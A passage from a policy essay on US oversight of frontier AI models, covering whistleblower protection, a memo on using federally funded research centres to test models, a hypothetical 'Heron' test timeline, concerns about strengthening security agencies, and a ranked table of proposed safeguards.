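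The law should also protect people who report suppressed findings. California's SB 53 protects developers' employees, but government testers need the same protection, since the White House stopped CAISI from publishing. Whistleblowing does little harm unless someone leaks information that should have stayed secret, and a protected channel to the committee would reduce that risk.

Legislators should review the rules regularly, but the drug-fee law shows the danger of making the whole system expire. Congress could instead vote every two years on how much risk to accept, and the old limit would stay in force if members could not agree.

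A citizen panel could help set that limit if it had a defined power. In 2004, British Columbia gathered 160 randomly chosen citizens to redesign its voting system, on a budget of C$5.5 million. Their proposal went straight to a referendum, where 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the required 60 per cent. A panel on AI could recommend which dangers the government should test for and how much risk is tolerable, and Congress would have to vote on its recommendations within 90 days. The panel should have no say over individual models, because the experts who brief it can steer it and its members could not see all the classified evidence.

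### The Federation of American Scientists proposal

On 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a memo by Mingyan Liu on repairing the review that Executive Order 14409 set up, without replacing the order. To stop the NSA from judging models alone against a standard it helped to set, Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing:

1. Government agencies develop the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
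2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a suitable research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps complete records.
4. It sends the Pentagon a classified report stating whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls below it or remains undetermined.
5. The director of the NSA uses the report to make the final decision.

The government's security checks on cloud services already divide the work this way.

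The full memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centres would need the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time staff, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows for the Pentagon's centres. They could start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, which works out to about $0.7 million to $3.3 million each in running costs. Liu calls the staffing figures hypothetical because the Pentagon does not publish what it assigns to each centre.

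In the memo, Liu also asks NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive new models early. A partner would have to show that it plays a real role in protecting critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure, provides a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage, and is willing to log its use of the model. A business relationship with the developer would not count in its favour. Liu cites an earlier partnership, run by the federal cybersecurity agency, that never published clear membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. Writing the new criteria would cost about $2.5 million.

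This would be an improvement, because the centres do not take developers' money and small water companies would know how to apply for early access. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes the centres as dependent on federal support and tied to a sponsoring agency for the long term. The sponsor here would be the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so a centre that wants more work has a reason to avoid contradicting its sponsor.

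Liu chose these centres over CAISSI because CAISSI has a small budget and the order keeps decisions among national security agencies. This choice makes the proposal easier to adopt, but it would leave testing voluntary, the findings secret and the government without a power to delay.

### Day 20 of a 30-day test

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron after a 30-day government test. On day 20, the testers find that in 6 of 20 attempts, Heron took control of software used by water companies.

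| Day | Present US arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer volunteers Heron | The developer must submit Heron, a version without safeguards, and its own test logs |
| 20 | Testers make the finding | Testers make the same finding |
| 21 | Officials can tell the developer and discuss which water companies should get early access | The agency warns the software's maker, and a second team repeats the test |
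| 30 | The developer may begin its release | The agency orders a delay of up to 30 days and gives written reasons |
| 38 | No further step required | A judge reviews the classified evidence and upholds the order |
| 50 | No further step required | The maker has fixed the software, and Heron, with new safeguards, fails in 50 attempts |
| 52 | No further step required | The developer releases Heron, and the agency prepares a public summary |

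The developer might well delay Heron under the present arrangement too. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models at the administration's request in June, although Stratfor reports that the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If the developer refused, officials could threaten it with export controls.

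But they could also let Heron go because they liked the company or wanted the model themselves. The public would probably never hear about the finding. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so neither the developer nor a water company could use it to demand a different decision.

The reformed arrangement is slower and still leaves some risk. Fifty failures in a row do not prove that Heron can never succeed. If its true success rate were 6 per cent, it would still fail all 50 attempts in about one test out of 22. Officials would have to judge that remaining risk against the limit Congress had set. If Heron would have earned $20 million a day, the 22-day delay would cost the developer $440 million. Because a mistaken test would be so expensive, a second team repeats it and a judge sees the result.

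### Would this feed Superpower?

A follower of Wolin could object that these reforms strengthen Superpower, the military and security side of government, which Wolin feared at least as much as he feared corporations. A law that gives officials every frontier model before release also gives them Heron's attack on water systems before anyone else has it. They could help fix the software or keep the flaw secret for use against another country. The developer would gain a powerful customer with a reason to protect it.

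Executive Order 14409 is already evidence for this fear. One of its stated aims is to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", and the NSA decides which models the order covers. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order's secrecy with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually review.

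Several of the safeguards could make the problem worse. A right to access models would be dangerous if the agency holding it wanted to use them for spying. A right to access logs might be worse, because logs can contain what millions of people typed in private. A power to delay without giving reasons would let officials trade approval for favours, much as Anthropic offered the government expanded access before the government lifted the export controls in June. Liu's proposal would improve the testing but leave it under the Pentagon.

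Publication, court review, congressional oversight and protection for government whistleblowers all work against Superpower, because they let outsiders see what officials do with their access. The access law should also put testing in a civilian agency. It should forbid that agency to pass models or logs to the security services for their own operations, and require it to report software flaws to the makers by a fixed date. NSA specialists could advise on tests without keeping the model. Access to logs of private conversations should require a warrant unless the agency has removed everything that identifies the user.

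These limits would not stop the NSA from buying a model like any other customer, and a determined president could put pressure on a civilian agency, as the nuclear case suggests. Sending each full report to the congressional committee and the agency's leaders at the same time would make it harder to suppress. The NSA already has privileged access to frontier models under a secret framework. If no part of the state had such access, the objection would be decisive. As things stand, a weak civilian tester would leave the NSA as the main public body that understands these models.

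### Which safeguards should come first?

Safeguards rank higher if they make others possible, and lower if they are expensive or could strengthen Superpower. The cost estimates are rough.

| Rank | Safeguard | Cost | Risk of feeding Superpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal access for a well-funded civilian tester | About $100 million a year, from fees | High without limits on use |
| 2 | Published findings and full reports to Congress | Staff time | Low |
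| 3 | Power to delay, with reasons and court review | Lost revenue for developers | Moderate |
| 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | Very little | Low |
| 5 | Published drafts and meetings | Very little | Low |
| 6 | A second supplier for important tasks | Duplicate contracts | Low |
| 7 | Limits on moves between firms and regulators | Fewer recruits | Low |
| 8 | A citizen panel on acceptable risk | Several million dollars per panel | Low |
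| 9 | A frontier model built by the government | Billions of dollars | Very high |

Access comes first because officials must find a danger before they can disclose it, explain it or delay a release over it. Congress should require access and publication together, since access alone would leave the public relying on officials it cannot check. The executive has already shown that it can stop a release, but no rule makes it explain why, so the power to delay is a lower priority than the duty to publish.

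The citizen panel ranks low mainly because nobody has tried one with real power over this subject, and a failed panel could discredit the idea. It would rank higher if Congress refused to set a limit on risk. A government-built frontier model ranks last because it would give the state a very capable system with no outside supplier that could refuse an order, as Anthropic did over the surveillance of Americans.
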